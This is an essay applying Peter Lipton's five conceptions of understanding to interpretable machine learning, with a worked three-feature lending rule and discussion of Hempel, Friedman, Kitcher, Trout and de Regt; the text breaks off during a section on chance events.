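# Peter Lipton's five conceptions of understanding, and which of them interpretable machine-learning models can give their users

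## Understanding why, and what interpretable models offer

A person can know that something is so without understanding why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of someone who knows that it is raining just by opening their eyes, but who may know almost nothing about what rain is or what caused it. Such knowledge can take little effort and can be gained one fact at a time. Understanding why usually takes more work, and it involves seeing how things are connected. Someone who understands why the coffee spilled, for example, has connected the spill with the knee that jogged the table.

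Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, asked what a person has to add to knowledge to get understanding, and compared five answers. His question also applies to machine learning, which his essay does not discuss. In machine learning, a computer program learns from examples how to make predictions instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers can now build programs, or "models", that predict very well but that nobody, including the engineers, can fully explain. A large field of research tries to make such models interpretable, which roughly means that people can understand them. Whether the researchers succeed depends partly on what counts as understanding.

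Lipton was born in New York in 1954, studied physics and philosophy, and wrote his Oxford doctorate on explanation and evidence. According to *Professor Peter Lipton*, an obituary from the Cambridge Department of History and Philosophy of Science, he joined the department in 1991 and headed it from 1996 until his death in 2007. His main work, *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), is about reasoning in which people accept the hypothesis that would, if correct, best explain their evidence. The five conceptions of understanding come from a shorter piece, *What Good Is an Explanation?*. Hon and Rakover, two scholars at the University of Haifa, published it in *Explanation* (2001), a volume that grew out of a conference they convened there in spring 1998.

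An explanation may be good for something else, such as finding out what is true, and it may also be worth having for itself. "Understanding" is Lipton's name for what makes it worth having for itself, and his five conceptions are five accounts of what that is:

- On the reason conception, to understand a fact is to have a good reason to believe it.
- On the familiarity conception, it is to have the fact related to what is already familiar.
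- On the unification conception, it is to see how the fact fits with others into one pattern.
- On the necessity conception, it is to see that the fact had to be so.
- On the causal conception, it is to know something about what caused it.

Reason and familiarity depend on what a person believes or is used to, while necessity and causation depend on how the world is, and unification can be defined either way. Lipton thought a reader could accept more than one conception, because different explanations may give different kinds of understanding and a single explanation may give several. He favoured the causal conception but granted that some good explanations are not causal.

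### Lipton's three tests

To compare the conceptions, Lipton picked out features of explanation that hardly anyone disputes, and checked whether each conception leaves room for them.

One is the gap between knowing and understanding. People who ask why the sky is blue already know that it is blue, so a good answer must give them something more. A conception of understanding is therefore wrong if it implies that everyone who knows a fact also understands it.

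Another feature is the why regress, in which any answer to a why-question can itself be met with "why?". Lipton's example is the moon. The same side always faces the earth because the moon takes exactly as long to spin once on its axis as it takes to travel once round the earth. Why those two periods are equal is a good but separate question, and a person who cannot answer it has still learned why the same side always faces us, so the regress is harmless. Lipton takes this to show that understanding is not like a substance that flows from the explanation into the thing explained, because an explanation can help us understand something even when nobody yet understands the explanation itself. A conception of understanding fails the test if it lets people use only those explanations that they have already explained.

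The last test concerns what Lipton, following the philosopher Carl Hempel, calls self-evidencing explanations, in which the thing explained is an essential part of the evidence for the explanation. For example, the light of a distant galaxy shows a red shift, meaning that its characteristic spectrum lies further towards the red than it would if the galaxy were at rest. The galaxy's motion away from us explains the shift, and the shift is an essential part of astronomers' evidence that the galaxy is moving away at that speed. This is circular in a sense, but harmless, because explaining the shift is a different relation from being supported by it. Lipton also gives a domestic example, in which he finds a teddy bear disembowelled on the living-room floor and infers that Rex has misbehaved again. Rex's conduct explains the mess, which is the only direct evidence of that conduct. Such explanations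 are common in science as well as at home, since people often accept a hypothesis because it would explain what they see. A conception of understanding that ruled them out would therefore be hard to take seriously.

In Lipton's own scoring only the causal conception passes all three tests without reservation, and the reason conception fails all three.

### A small model: the lending rule

Interpretable models come in very different sizes, and it helps to have one small enough to hold in the head. Suppose that a lender trains a model on its records of past loans, and that the training produces a rule with three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a job, has savings, and has ever missed a payment. Each feature counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The rule computes

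score = 2 × job + savings − 2 × missed payment

and the lender approves the loan if the score is at least 1. Three yes-or-no features allow eight kinds of applicant, so the rule's entire behaviour fits in a short table.

| Job | Savings | Missed payment | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | approve |
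| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

The score is a linear model, a weighted sum of the inputs. Computer scientists commonly treat linear models as the clearest case of a model that people can understand, and the philosopher Räz (2024) examines why in *ML interpretability*. Each weight shows how strongly its input counts. The contributions add up without interacting. The same change in an input always makes the same change in the output, so savings are worth one point whoever has them.

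That last property holds for the score but not for the verdict, because of the cut-off at 1. Savings turn a refusal into an approval for an applicant with no job and no missed payment, but change nothing for an applicant with a job and no missed payment, whom the lender would have approved anyway. The lender approves exactly those applicants who have at least two of three things: a job, savings and a clean payment record. This pattern is hard to see from the weights, because savings carry half the weight of a job yet count just as much towards the verdict. Someone could memorise all eight rows without noticing it, so a person can know what even a model this small does without understanding it.

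### Three families of interpretation method

The lending rule is interpretable by design, meaning that people can follow it without any further tool. So are small decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. But the computer scientist Zachary Lipton pointed out in "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" that even a linear model gets hard to grasp when it has a great many inputs. No loan officer could keep track of a linear lending rule with three thousand features, for example. Räz accepts the point and adds that it applies to every kind of model, which seems right.

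Many of the most successful models are deep neural networks, which pass their input through successive layers of simple units joined by numerical weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers can read every weight, compute the output for any input, repeat an experiment exactly, and change any part of the network at any point. Even with this access, which biologists do not have to a cell, researchers typically cannot say how the network performs its task. This is an especially clear example of the gap in Lipton's first test.

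One response is to keep the network and explain its output post hoc, using a separate method after training. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, describe two common types of post hoc explanation, following Zachary Lipton's division of the field. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to its classification, such as regions of a photograph. Other methods fit a simple model that roughly reproduces the network's predictions, at least for inputs close to the one in question. The user learns from either type something about how outputs relate to inputs, but not how the network works inside. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has warned that such explanations are often unreliable and can mislead, and she recommends building interpretable models instead.

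Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts and what those parts do, much as a physiologist explains circulation by the heart and its valves. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe the field as a search for mechanisms and place it among the attempts to explain models to theorists rather than to the public. In a typical experiment, researchers switch off a component, or replace its activity with activity from another input, and observe the effect on the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a stricter definition, under which a mechanistic explanation must concern the network itself rather than the product a company has built around it, refer to things really present in the network, trace the causal steps from input to output without gaps, and be open to refutation.

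They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and they distinguish this from also matching the steps by which the model reached them. The distinction matters for every method of this kind. In the lending example, "Approve anyone with two of the three things in their favour" is behaviourally faithful because it gives the right verdict for all eight applicants. But it is false as an account of how the lender's program reaches those verdicts, because the program adds and subtracts weighted points and never counts favourable facts. Faithfulness in the fuller sense, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output, is harder to check than agreement on outputs, because someone has to look at more than the outputs.

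### A prediction, a reason to trust it, and an understanding of it

The applicant has no job, has savings, and has missed a payment. The score is 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, and the lender refuses the loan.

If the lender treats a low score as a forecast that the applicant will not repay, that forecast is a prediction. If the lender has also checked the rule against thousands of old loans and found it nearly always right, the lender has a good justification for relying on the forecast, even without any idea of how the rule works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to the word of an oracle: people may have grounds to believe it, but those grounds lie outside what the oracle tells them, such as in its track record or in what they know of its training.

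Understanding the prediction is different again. It might mean seeing that the missed payment took away two points, the savings gave back only one, and there was no job to make up the rest. A loan officer could know the rule's track record without understanding the prediction in this way. People perhaps notice less often that the applicant could follow the arithmetic perfectly and still have no reason to think the rule is any good at predicting who will repay.

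European data protection law gives people subject to automated decisions a right to an explanation. Beisbart and Räz say that such people arguably want the reasons that justify the decision rather than a scientific explanation of it. Telling a loan applicant "You missed a payment, and the computer subtracts two points for that" explains the refusal but does little to show that it was reasonable. Beisbart and Räz add that the two demands overlap, because a lender could hardly give its justifying reasons without explaining the decision to some extent.

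People can also feel that they understand something when they don't. Hempel distrusted talk of understanding for this reason, since a poor explanation can satisfy people completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives conspiracy theorists as an example. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, later distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and argued that a person can have either without the other. An applicant's feeling that they understand the letter of refusal therefore doesn't show that they do.

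### Why this output, and why is the world like that?

Someone who asks "Why was this applicant a bad risk?" may be asking about the model (why the rule gave −1) or about the world (why people who have missed a payment so often fail to repay, if they do). In Räz's terms, answering the first question takes understanding *of* a model, and answering the second takes understanding *with* a model.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the philosopher John Greco's distinction between the object of understanding, which is the thing understood, and its vehicle, which is whatever represents that thing to us. Most people use a map of Midtown Manhattan as a vehicle for understanding how the streets are laid out. They could also study the map's own colours and typefaces, and then the map would be the object. A trained model can also be either a vehicle or an object. Understanding the model completely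 still leaves much to learn about the thing it represents, and vice versa.

With the lending rule, one line of arithmetic fully answers the question about the model but leaves the question about the world almost entirely open. People might miss payments because they have lost income, and default for the same reason. Some people might be careless with money all their lives. Or the lender's records might be unrepresentative, in which case the −2 reflects nothing in the world. The weight would be −2 in each of these cases, so examining it can't show which one is true.

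The why regress leads from one question to the other. The applicant may learn that the missed payment took two points off the score, and then ask why it took off two. The answer might describe the training, in which the lender's procedure arrived at this number from the old loans. Räz treats that as a separate topic from understanding the finished model. Or the answer might be about borrowers and their lives. If Lipton is right about the regress, an applicant who gets neither answer still understands something about the refusal, just as someone can understand why the moon keeps the same face towards us without knowing why its periods of rotation and orbit match.

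Philosophers disagree about how much understanding the world through a model depends on understanding the model itself. De Regt and his co-author Dennis Dieks hold that scientists understand a phenomenon only through means that are intelligible to them, which would make an opaque network a poor instrument for understanding anything. The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks scientists are usually held back by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing they want to understand, rather than by the network's opacity.

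## Understanding as a reason to believe, and as familiarity

On the reason conception, which Lipton rejects, to understand a fact is to have a good reason to believe it. A lender whose model has a good record has a good reason to believe the model's forecasts, so on this conception the lender also understands why they come true. That sounds wrong, but the conception descends from the account of scientific explanation that dominated philosophy until the 1970s, and it takes some work to see where it fails.

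### Hempel on what was to be expected

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a good scientific explanation is a logically valid argument. Its premises state at least one universal law and the particular circumstances, and its conclusion is the fact to be explained. The lending rule can serve as an example if we treat it as a law of nature. The lender refuses everyone who scores below 1, and this applicant scores −1, so the lender refuses this applicant. In 1965 Hempel added that such an argument shows that the event "was to be expected", and that in this sense it enables us to understand why the event occurred. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) point out in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* that Hempel would speak of understanding only in a sense closely tied to the logic of the argument, and left anything more to psychology.

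The reason conception keeps the expectation but drops the demand for laws. Lipton grants that it has some attractions. People who ask "why?" sometimes want a reason to believe something, and the word "reason" covers both a reason for believing something and the reason why it is so. If the conception were right, a single account would cover both kinds of question. It also relies on the notion of a reason for belief, which any theory of knowledge already needs, and so avoids philosophers' disputes about what causes and necessities are.

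Expectation turned out to be a weak point in Hempel's account, even apart from Lipton's tests. A radioactive atom may decay in a particular minute although the decay was very unlikely, and physicists know the statistical law that governs it. Hempel refused to call anything an explanation if it left the event improbable. The philosopher Peter Railton thought it better to accept that the law can explain such an event without giving us reason to expect it. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, sides with Railton. He notes that Hempel closed his 1965 essay by describing explanation differently, as showing how events fit into a network of laws, with no mention of expectation. Salmon suspects that Hempel never noticed the difference.

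### The computer adviser

Lipton's main counterexample is a case of knowing that something is true without understanding why. Your computer adviser, an honest expert, tells you that your hard disc is severely fragmented, meaning that it stores its files in scattered pieces. You now have an excellent reason to believe that the disc is fragmented, but no idea why it is. Much of what people know rests on reasons of this kind, so the reason conception would imply that they understand nearly everything they know.

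The why regress is also a problem for the reason conception, but only if "reason" has a fairly demanding sense. Suppose one claim gives you a reason to believe another only when you have a reason to believe the first. On that conception, having a reason to believe the first claim is understanding it. So nobody could explain anything by a fact they did not already understand, and the moon's equal periods would explain nothing until somebody had explained them. A defender might reply that a claim can be a reason even when nothing supports it, but then a wild guess would be a reason to believe whatever follows from it, and it could hardly be a *good* one.

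Self-evidencing explanations are the hardest case for this conception. If the disembowelled bear is Lipton's reason for believing that Rex misbehaved, the misbehaviour can't also be his reason for believing that the bear was disembowelled, because that would be circular. Yet the misbehaviour still explains the state of the bear. So explaining something must differ from giving a reason to believe it.

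Hempel's phrase "was to be expected" might mean only that a person who had known the laws and circumstances beforehand would have expected the event. Nobody then has to believe in the bear because of Rex, so the circularity disappears. But this is no longer the reason conception, because the explanation doesn't have to supply a reason that anyone actually uses. This reading also admits arguments that explain nothing. An astronomer can deduce from the red shift and the laws of light that a galaxy is moving away, so the motion was to be expected given the shift. But as Lipton observes, the red shift doesn't explain the motion.

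### An opaque model in the adviser's place

Lipton's example applies to machine learning with little change. Suppose the lender replaces its three-feature rule with a deep neural network that nobody can follow. The network forecasts that a borrower will stop paying in the spring, and she does. Of its last thousand forecasts of this kind, 950 came true, so the lender had an excellent reason to believe this one, but it still does not know why she stopped paying. If a better network got 999 out of a thousand right, the lender would have a stronger reason to believe each forecast but would not understand the borrower any better. The reason conception, however, implies that the lender's understanding would improve.

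It can still be reasonable to believe a network's forecast without understanding either the network or the thing it forecasts. The philosopher J. D. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, describes decades of research in which simple statistical rules forecast people's future performance better than experts did. Admissions and hiring officers who interview candidates without a fixed plan do worse than rules that ignore the interviews, and the interviews make the officers' forecasts less reliable. Yet the officers feel that they have gained insight into the candidate, a feeling the rule doesn't give its users. Trout also draws a comparison with eyesight, since people are justified in believing what they see although most of them know nothing about how the eye turns light into nerve signals.

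The adviser, if she is good at her job, can probably tell you why the disc is fragmented. Her customers can leave the understanding to her, much as most people leave it to physicists to understand why the sky is blue. Some early programs could also be checked for their reasons. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) gives the example of MYCIN, which advised doctors on antimicrobial drugs by applying explicit rules, so a physician could inspect its reasoning along with its advice. With an opaque network, the understanding the lender lacks may not exist anywhere, so the lender can't treat its own ignorance as a sensible division of labour.

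### When "why?" asks for evidence

The best defence of the reason conception is that some why-questions ask for a reason to believe. If someone says that a bank is about to fail, and a listener asks "Why?", the answer may be "My sister works there, and she told me." This doesn't explain the failure, but it may satisfy a listener who only doubted the news.

Questions about a model's predictions often ask for a reason to believe them. A loan officer who asks why a borrower will default usually doesn't yet know that the borrower will, so "The network has been right 95 times in a hundred" is a relevant answer. The reasons a model gives with its answer may also be good evidence for the answer, even if they don't describe what produced it.

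The defence saves the reason conception as an account of these questions, and it shows that an opaque model's track record can legitimately give users a reason to believe its predictions. It doesn't save the conception as an account of understanding. A listener who accepts that the bank will fail can still sensibly ask, "I don't doubt it, but why?", and the sister's word doesn't help answer that, however reliable she is.

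### Making the strange familiar

On the familiarity conception, we fail to understand what strikes us as strange, and an explanation helps by relating it to things we are used to. This fits the fact that people often ask why something happened when it surprised them, but seldom when everything went as expected.

The familiarity conception can also account for questions about everyday things. Most people never wonder why the moon keeps the same face towards the earth. Lipton suspects they assume that the moon isn't spinning, so there seems to be nothing to explain. Once they learn that it spins exactly once per orbit, the familiar moon seems strange. The lending rule can have a similar effect. An officer may have used it for years without curiosity, until a colleague points out the odd fact that savings count for as much as a job in the verdict.

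The familiarity conception passes Lipton's first test because people can know a thing and still find it strange. It has trouble with the why regress if whatever is familiar is understood and only the familiar can explain, since then only something already understood could explain anything. A defender could reasonably deny that whatever is familiar is understood, because a blue sky is very familiar and few people understand it. But that reply undermines the conception. If a thing can be thoroughly familiar and still not understood, then making something familiar isn't enough to make anyone understand it.

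Lipton gives two slightly different verdicts on whether the familiarity conception allows self-evidencing explanations. His summary table has "no", while in the text he says it is "unclear". His worry is that an explanation must already be familiar if it is to make a surprising fact less surprising, and it would be odd for that fact to be essential evidence for something familiar. The text seems closer to the truth than the table. Rex's *habit* of destroying toys may be familiar even when the stuffing on the floor is the only evidence that he did it *this time*. Whether that is enough depends on whether the particular event or only the kind of event has to be familiar, and nobody has stated the conception precisely enough to settle this.

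### Explaining the familiar by the unfamiliar

Hempel and the philosopher Michael Friedman raised the more damaging objection that scientists often explain familiar things by unfamiliar ones. For example, they explain the familiar blue of the sky by how molecules scatter light of different wavelengths, which is unfamiliar to most people. If understanding meant relating things to what we are used to, much of modern physics would reduce our understanding.

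What counts as familiar in physics has also varied between people and periods. De Regt and colleagues recall that Lord Kelvin tested whether he understood something in physics by asking whether "we" could make a mechanical model of it. Many nineteenth-century physicists agreed with him, but no such model worked for quantum theory. Erwin Schrödinger complained that physicists could not understand what they could not picture in space and time, whereas Werner Heisenberg thought that a theory nobody could picture might still give understanding. Friedman wanted a theory of explanation that did not depend on such differences of taste and period, and he denied that a scientific explanation works by making a phenomenon seem natural or familiar.

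Trout criticises the familiarity conception but doubts that quantum mechanics refutes it so easily. A theory that is strange to the public may give a trained physicist the sense that the pieces fit together. This is a fair reply, but it makes understanding depend even more openly on the audience, which was Friedman's original complaint. It also leaves out whether the explanation is true. A loan officer may find the rule "two of three things in the applicant's favour" more familiar than a sum of weighted points, but the rule is still a false account of the lender's program, however familiar it becomes.

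### Trout and de Regt on the feeling of understanding

When an explanation makes something strange seem familiar, people often feel that they now understand it. Trout criticizes treating this feeling as a sign that the explanation is good. The feeling would be such a sign only if it came more often with accurate explanations than with inaccurate ones, and he argues that it doesn't. Galen presumably felt that he understood melancholy when he wrongly attributed it to black bile. Ptolemy was sure that the earth was at the center of the universe, and thought it pointless to look for any further cause of heavy objects falling towards it.

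Trout traces much of the feeling to two well-studied psychological biases. One is hindsight. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely they thought various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had happened, and lower probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had not. After three to six months, 84 per cent of them showed the bias. People also explain events after they happen, so they are liable to feel that they could have predicted them. This is a problem for anyone who takes "it was to be expected" to describe how an explanation feels, because knowing the outcome can produce that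 feeling without any explanation. Hempel's logical sense of the phrase avoids this problem, since an argument's validity doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it.

The other bias is overconfidence. In a 1977 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, people answered questions about common causes of death in the United States and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right about 99 per cent of the time but were right only 73 per cent of the time. Even at odds between 10,000 and a million to 1, they were right only 85 to 90 per cent of the time. Trout suspects that the feeling of having understood acts as a signal to stop looking, so a false explanation can survive simply because it is satisfying.

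These experiments support Trout less directly than he suggests, because they measured people's confidence in facts and their memory of old forecasts, not their judgements of explanations. He says there is no reason to think that answers to why-questions escape the same bias, which is plausible but still an inference from one kind of judgement to another. Psychologists have since tested felt understanding of models more directly. Trout's historical cases are also hand-picked, and he admits that the feeling has sometimes accompanied excellent explanations, as when Darwin found natural selection so satisfactory. He does show that the feeling can be strong when the explanation is false, which gives a user deciding whether to trust an explanation of a model's output good reason not to rely on the feeling alone.

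Henk de Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, replied that Trout had dismissed understanding as irrelevant to knowledge or even dangerous to it. De Regt thinks the "aha" feeling has no role in justifying anything. Lipton, writing later, gave the feeling more credit. For de Regt, understanding rests on scientists' skills and on theories that are intelligible to them, meaning roughly that they can see what sort of consequences a theory has. This depends on people and their training, but it isn't a mere feeling, since a person either can use the theory or can't. Trout, in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, answered that de Regt had misread him. He said he had attacked counterfeit understanding and had never called the genuine kind worthless.

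Trout and de Regt agree about the feeling but disagree about whether understanding requires truth. Trout thinks that only accurate explanations give genuine understanding. De Regt came to hold, in *Scientific understanding*, that understanding a phenomenon is the skill of using an intelligible theory to predict how it will behave, and that the theory need not be true. In the lending example, an officer who thinks in terms of "two of three things in the applicant's favour" can predict all eight verdicts without doing any arithmetic. That officer seems to understand the lender's verdicts by de Regt's standard but not by Trout's, because the rule is a convenient but false account of what produces them. Someone who just runs an opaque network and reads off its forecasts meets neither standard, because that person has no intelligible theory to use and no accurate explanation.

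## Understanding as unification, and as necessity

A loan officer who thinks in terms of "two of three things in the applicant's favour" replaces eight separate verdicts with one rule. On the unification conception, understanding a fact means seeing how it fits with others into one pattern, so she has gained understanding. The necessity conception requires her to see that the verdict had to be what it was. Lipton thought unification a promising addition to his preferred causal conception and had some sympathy for necessity, since not every good explanation cites causes. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, likewise counts structural, statistical and mathematical explanations as non-causal.

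### Friedman on accepting fewer facts

*Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (Friedman, 1974) gives the best-known early version of the unification conception. Its main example is the kinetic theory, which explains how gases behave by the motions of their molecules. Physicists can derive the Boyle–Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, from the assumption that gases consist of molecules obeying the laws of mechanics. Friedman says that this derivation alone would only replace one brute fact with another and add nothing to our understanding. But the same assumption also yields Graham's law, about how fast gases diffuse, and the amounts of heat that gases take up as they warm, so one fact replaces three unconnected ones. The laws of mechanics also cover the orbits of the planets and the fall of bodies near the earth, which reduces the number of unconnected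 facts further.

On the unification view, understanding is "global rather than local". Deriving the behaviour of gases from mechanics improves our overall picture of the world by reducing the number of facts we simply have to accept, but it does not make that behaviour natural or inevitable. The remaining facts can be as strange as those of quantum mechanics, so this view avoids the problem that modern physics poses for the familiarity conception.

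Friedman also used the view to answer an old complaint that science explains nothing because it only replaces one puzzle with another. The usual reply is that a fact can explain something even if nobody has explained the fact itself. Friedman thought this reply incomplete, since the critic can still ask what we gain overall from the replacement. He answered that we replace several puzzles with one.

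### The trouble with counting

It is hard to say how many facts we accept when we accept a theory. If we join the Boyle–Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion with "and", we get a single sentence, but it explains nothing. Calling it several laws doesn't solve the problem, because any law can be split. If P is a consequence of a law S, then S is logically equivalent to the pair "P" and "if P, then S".

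Friedman's solution is to count only sentences that people could have separate grounds for accepting. Experimenters can test the Boyle–Charles law without testing Kepler's, so the long sentence still counts as at least four laws. But if the only reason to accept "if P, then S" is that S is true, splitting S doesn't turn it into two laws. Roughly, a law explains its consequences if accepting it lowers the number of separately acceptable laws we need to state them. Friedman admits that he has nothing very illuminating to say about when grounds are separate.

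The philosopher Philip Kitcher agreed with the motivation but not with the definition. In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, he notes that the definition ran into technical difficulties, and Newton's theory can illustrate one. Physicists derive Kepler's laws from Newton's laws of motion together with his law of gravitation. If they have separate grounds for each of these laws, the combination counts as several laws. Accepting the combination doesn't lower the count, because the separate laws are among its consequences. None of them yields Kepler's laws by itself. The definition would then exclude one of the best examples of unification in science.

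The lending rule has a similar problem. The lender approves an applicant exactly when

2 × job + savings − 2 × missed payment ≥ 1

and this one inequality yields all eight verdicts. But it says no more about the verdicts than the table of eight rows does, and an auditor could check each row separately. By Friedman's count there are still eight facts. Someone who had grasped the inequality would be no better off than someone who had memorised the table, which seems wrong.

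### Kitcher's argument patterns

Kitcher counts the ways of deriving facts, not the facts themselves. He calls each way an argument pattern, which consists of an argument with blanks, instructions for filling them, and a note of which lines are premises and which follow from others. One of his example lines is "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", where A stands for a gene variant, P stands for a trait, and "homozygous" means having inherited the variant from both parents. A geneticist can derive many conclusions from the same pattern by filling in the blanks differently.

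For the lending rule, the pattern starts with an applicant's values J, S and M for job, savings and missed payment. It computes 2J + S − 2M and ends with "approve" if the result is at least 1 and "refuse" if not. The instructions are to replace each letter with a 0 or a 1 from the application form. There are eight ways to do this, so one pattern gives eight verdicts. A person who has memorised the table has the same eight verdicts but no single pattern for deriving them.

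Kitcher proposes that the explanations available to a scientific community are the derivations that best unify what it believes. A set of derivations unifies better if it reaches more conclusions, uses fewer patterns, and uses stricter ones. Strictness matters because a loose enough pattern fits every argument. He gives no formula for trading off these criteria, and accepts that sometimes there may be no fact about which set is best. He also requires people to apply patterns consistently, so someone who accepts a pattern as explaining the path of Mars can't refuse it when it yields the path of Venus.

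We can still cheat by using the pattern "The lender's verdict is V", with instructions to replace V with an entry from the table. This one pattern gives all eight conclusions, and it is strict because it permits nothing else. Kitcher tries to block such tricks by requiring patterns to use "projectable" terms, roughly those we are willing to generalise from observed cases to new ones. "Has missed a payment" is such a term, and "is in row 3 or row 7" presumably isn't. The requirement is reasonable, but it means we need a view about which similarities are real before we can count patterns.

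A more serious limitation for anyone hoping to understand a model is that a false account can unify its verdicts as well as a true one. The two-of-three rule is false of the lender's program, but it also yields all eight verdicts from a single pattern, and an officer might well find it simpler. A defender of unification can reply that we should consider the scores as well as the verdicts. An applicant with only savings and a clean record scores 1, while an applicant with only a job and a clean record scores 2, and the two-of-three rule doesn't distinguish them. An officer who wants to derive the scores too does better with the weighted sum. This is a good reply, provided the officer can see the scores.

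### The flagpole and its shadow

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow on level ground. Anyone who knows the pole's height, the sun's elevation and the fact that light travels in straight lines can derive the length of the shadow, and the derivation explains it. They can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length, but that doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres high. The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger used such cases against Hempel in the 1960s. They are also a problem for the unification conception, because we could derive the heights of a great many tall objects from their shadows in the same way.

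Kitcher answers that we already have a much more general way of deriving the sizes of things, by tracing how they began and how they have changed since. For a flagpole, we start with the height the designer intended and add that nothing has altered the pole much since. The same pattern works, with more effort, for organisms, stars and mountain ranges. Adding a pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give us one more pattern and no new conclusions, and using it instead would lose us conclusions, because an object in the dark casts no shadow.

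The critic can try again by appealing to the shadow that an object *would* cast if somebody lit it. Kitcher points out that glass would then need an opaque coating, and a galaxy would need an imaginary screen behind it. An embryologist deriving the surface area of an embryo's gut would have to suppose that somebody had unrolled the lining and shone a light on it. Kitcher concludes that these dispositions have nothing in common that would make them a single pattern.

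He treats irrelevant facts similarly. A magician casts a spell on some table salt, which then dissolves in water. All salt under a spell dissolves in water, so we can derive what happened, but the spell explains nothing. Chemists have a pattern for deriving salt's dissolving from its molecular structure, and it works with or without spells. The magician's pattern would therefore be an extra one that adds no conclusions.

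A critic might find these answers ingenious but backwards, because the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height for the simple reason that it doesn't cause it, however many patterns we use elsewhere. Kitcher reverses this order. In his view, we judge that shadows depend on poles because our best unified system of beliefs derives shadows from poles. He thinks most people pick up their causal beliefs from their community rather than by counting patterns. He acknowledges that if a radically different system derived the pole's height from its shadow and unified our beliefs equally well, his account would imply that we had been wrong to dismiss that derivation as an explanation.

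That consequence seems hard to accept. A child who waves a hand in front of a lamp and watches the shadow move learns that the shadow depends on the hand, without any view about how to systematise science. Kitcher has a better argument about general laws. Noble gases such as neon hardly ever combine with other substances, and chemists explain this by their full outer shells of electrons. The full shells are only one of countless things in the causal history of any encounter between neon and another substance. Kitcher argues that a general theory of how elements combine singles out the shells. Even someone who thinks explanations are about causes may therefore need unification to say which causes matter.

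### Lipton's "maybe"

The unification conception easily passes two of Lipton's tests. It allows for knowledge without understanding, because a person can know a fact without being able to fit it together with anything else. It also allows for self-evidencing explanations, because one piece of a pattern can be evidence for the whole pattern while the whole pattern explains the piece.

Lipton's table has "maybe" for whether unification accounts for the why regress. He worries that an explanation that unifies other facts is presumably itself unified with them. It would then already be understood, so this conception would not allow for explanations that we don't yet understand. But he suggests we could say that explaining a fact means placing it in a *wider* pattern. An explanation could do this even if we have no still wider pattern in which to place the explanation itself.

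The second, wider-pattern reading is better, and Friedman seems to have held it. He says that physicists may explain other things by the behaviour of fundamental particles without understanding why the particles behave as they do. On the first reading, fitting together is mutual, so the laws of mechanics would count as understood because so much else fits with them. Yet a person can know everything that follows from those laws and have no idea why they hold. The wider-pattern reading changes the answer from "maybe" to "yes", because an applicant can see how the inequality covers her own refusal and seven other cases, even if nobody has told her why a missed payment takes away two points.

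### Showing that it had to happen

Many people have thought that explanations work by making things seem inevitable, though Friedman denied it. In an anatomy textbook of 1841, Jacob Henle wrote that explaining a physiological fact means deducing "its necessity" from the laws of physics and chemistry. Lipton cites a 1980 paper by the philosopher Clark Glymour for a recent version of this necessity conception, which holds that explanations somehow show that the phenomenon had to occur.

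According to van Fraassen, in *Glymour on Evidence and Explanation*, Glymour used his account of explanation to argue that we can have more reason to believe one theory than another even if they are empirically equivalent, meaning roughly that they agree about everything we could observe. Van Fraassen saw this as a challenge to his own empiricism. If Glymour is right, a theory's power to explain can count in favour of its truth when observation can't distinguish it from a rival.

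Salmon calls the general idea the modal conception of explanation, where "modal" means concerning necessity and possibility. We explain an event that, for all we knew, might not have happened by showing that it had to happen, given the circumstances. Salmon adds that the explanation must give the circumstances and laws that made the event necessary. If an infallible oracle told us that a bridge had been bound to collapse, we would know that the collapse was necessary and still not know why.

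The necessity conception allows for knowledge without understanding, since we often know that something happened without knowing that it had to. It also allows for self-evidencing explanations. For example, a galaxy's speed can make its red shift necessary even though the red shift is our evidence for that speed.

The flagpole is a problem for the necessity conception too. Given the length of the shadow, the position of the sun and the laws of light, the pole *had* to be ten metres high. If necessity given some other facts were enough for understanding, we would understand why the pole is that high from its shadow, and we don't. A defender needs to say which facts can count as making something necessary. The natural answer is its causes, which makes this conception nearly the same as the causal one.

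### Chance events

Some events don't have to happen, so the unlikely radioactive decay is a problem for the necessity account as well as Hempel's. Kitcher recalls another case, which Michael Scriven made famous. A mayor gets paresis, a disease of the brain, and the explanation is that he had untreated syphilis. Few people with untreated syphilis get paresis, so the syphilis didn't make his paresis necessary, or even likely, but it still seems to explain why he got it.

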